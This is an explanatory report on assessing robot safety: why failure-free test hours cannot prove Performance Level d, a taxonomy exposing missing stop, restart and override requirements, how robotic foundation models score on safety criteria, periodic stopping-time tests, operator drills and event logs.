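Performance Level d, the usual grade for robot safety functions, allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 million hours without such a failure, or 342 years for one robot. A hundred robots would need almost three and a half years, and a relevant design change in that time would largely restart the count. Showing Performance Level e would take ten times as long.

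Designers therefore calculate the rate from component data and the circuit's structure, and rely on strict development rules for software. Tests with broken wires and frozen software check the assumptions behind the calculation, for example that the module detects a bridged channel.

Engineers can also combine evidence from design and testing mathematically. *Conservative Bayesian inference* starts with their prior confidence in a system and updates it with failure-free operation. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), high prior confidence can reduce the test mileage for a driverless vehicle to a feasible level. However, engineers who overrate their design will drive too few miles to discover the mistake. Every software version still needs some road testing, because a new version can be less reliable than the old one.

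### Finding requirements that nobody wrote down

A robot can pass every test on the list and still be unsafe if the list has gaps. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, offer a way to look for them. The researchers, from NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Manchester, collected 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers, and sorted them into six categories:

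- **Information sharing and awareness**, such as announcing a mode change.
- **Control and coordination**, such as who may restart the robot.
- **Communication and decision support**, such as explaining a recommendation.
- **Safety and risk mitigation**, such as safe modes, recovery and shut-down.
- **Team performance monitoring**, such as noticing that the operator is tired.
- **Team capabilities and authority**, such as what the robot can do and what its users need to know.

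The main categories divide into 21 subcategories. To check them, the researchers sorted another 448 requirements from 19 sources in six fields, including healthcare, manufacturing and defence. They placed 412 in a subcategory, and the other 36 fitted only a main category.

An assessor assigns each requirement in a specification to a subcategory, then looks at which subcategories are empty. These are likely to be the ones that matter most for stopping and handover. Of the 448 requirements, only one dealt with recovery from failure, three with starting or restarting the robot, and four with override and shut-down. None covered telling the operator that a decision aid can't handle a problem.

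Mavridou and colleagues consider this a real gap in how people specify robots. Their selection may exaggerate the gap, because they left out 375 statements that did not concern teamwork, and some of those could be rules for a plain stop button. The second collection also relied heavily on papers from one research conference. It shows that writers on human-robot teamwork rarely specify restarts, but it does not show that safety standards neglect them.

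A requirement that fills a subcategory of the taxonomy also has to be testable. One example in the taxonomy requires giving the operator enough information to "intervene effectively". An assessor has to turn that into something measurable, for instance that 59 out of 59 operators choose a safe action within 20 seconds.

### What the robot's AI model contributes

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assesses how ready robotic foundation models are for factory work. These models are broadly trained and can adapt to many tasks or robots, and vision-language-action models are one kind. The researchers, from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, checked the publications on 324 such models against 149 criteria.

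Only 3.4% of the models met any of the 18 safety criteria, and 5.2% met any of the 15 on interaction with people. These criteria include letting operators interrupt the robot at any time, allowing only one active operator with an explicit handover, and keeping a permanent log of safety events. The best model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 12% of all criteria. Four in five publications contained something relevant to real-time safety monitoring, but only one model met that criterion.

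A language model made all 48,276 decisions, with instructions to reject anything a publication didn't clearly support. On three models that an expert also rated, its decisions matched the expert's in 96.6% of cases, but it missed 23% of the criteria the expert considered met. This check provides little evidence of its accuracy on safety and interaction, because the expert found only one criterion met in each across all three models.

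The low scores also reflect what researchers choose to publish. Papers on new models seldom mention the robot's emergency stop button, so the scores don't show that the robots lacked one. They do mean that the model probably won't supply the stop, the handover rules or the log. The rest of the system has to supply them, so the assessor should test the complete robot rather than accept the model's benchmark results.

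### Retesting and drills

Brakes wear, so a robot that passed its stopping test in January may take longer to stop by December. If its stopping time rises from 0.49 to 0.59 seconds, a person walking towards it gets 16 centimetres closer before it stops. Universal Robots' *Testing Stopping Performance* recommends periodic tests for this reason, except where the risk reduction is based on the arm's own monitoring of stopping time or distance. That monitoring covers only the arm, so a scanner or relay outside it still needs testing.

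Omron's *espe stop time testing* suggests testing light curtains and similar devices every 12 months for Type 2 and every 6 months for Type 4, the class for higher risks. Omron sells this service, so it has an interest in frequent tests, but the intervals are a reasonable starting point. Plotting the measured stop times is more useful than recording only that each test passed, because the plot can show a gradual increase before the robot exceeds its limit.

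COVR requires a new validation after any change to the robot program, because the program often includes the safety settings. It also advises locking the controller against unauthorised changes. Repeating the full validation would be hard to sustain for a robot whose AI model changes every week. If the stop path and its speed limits are separate from the model, the measured stopping distances should remain valid, but tests of stopping mid-task need repeating with each new version.

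Operators need practice too. In a short drill, a supervisor points to a robot and asks whoever is nearest to stop it, then notes how long this takes and which button the person chooses. Other drills can cover freeing a trapped dummy and taking over a robot from the control room. Agency workers should do the stop drill on their first day. If people do noticeably worse six months after a drill than three months after, the site should hold drills more often.

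### The event log

To show an investigator whether anyone tried to stop the robot, and what happened next, the log should contain:

- the time of each stop command, the device it came from, and when the robot lost power and came to rest
- the robot's mode, speed, load and software version, and who or what was in control
- each handover request as it appeared on the operator's screen, including the camera picture, with the answer and its time
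- faults, lost links, resets and restarts, including commands that the robot rejected

All the clocks have to agree, or an investigator can't tell whether the operator pressed the button before or after the collision. The log should cover at least the 30 seconds before each event, with a copy stored outside the robot, where a power cut or a crash can't destroy it. The log should also record button presses that had no effect, since these may be the only evidence of a failed stop.

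The assessor can test the log by giving the records of one trial to a colleague who wasn't there. If the colleague can't work out who pressed what, when the robot reacted and why it started again, an investigator won't be able to either.
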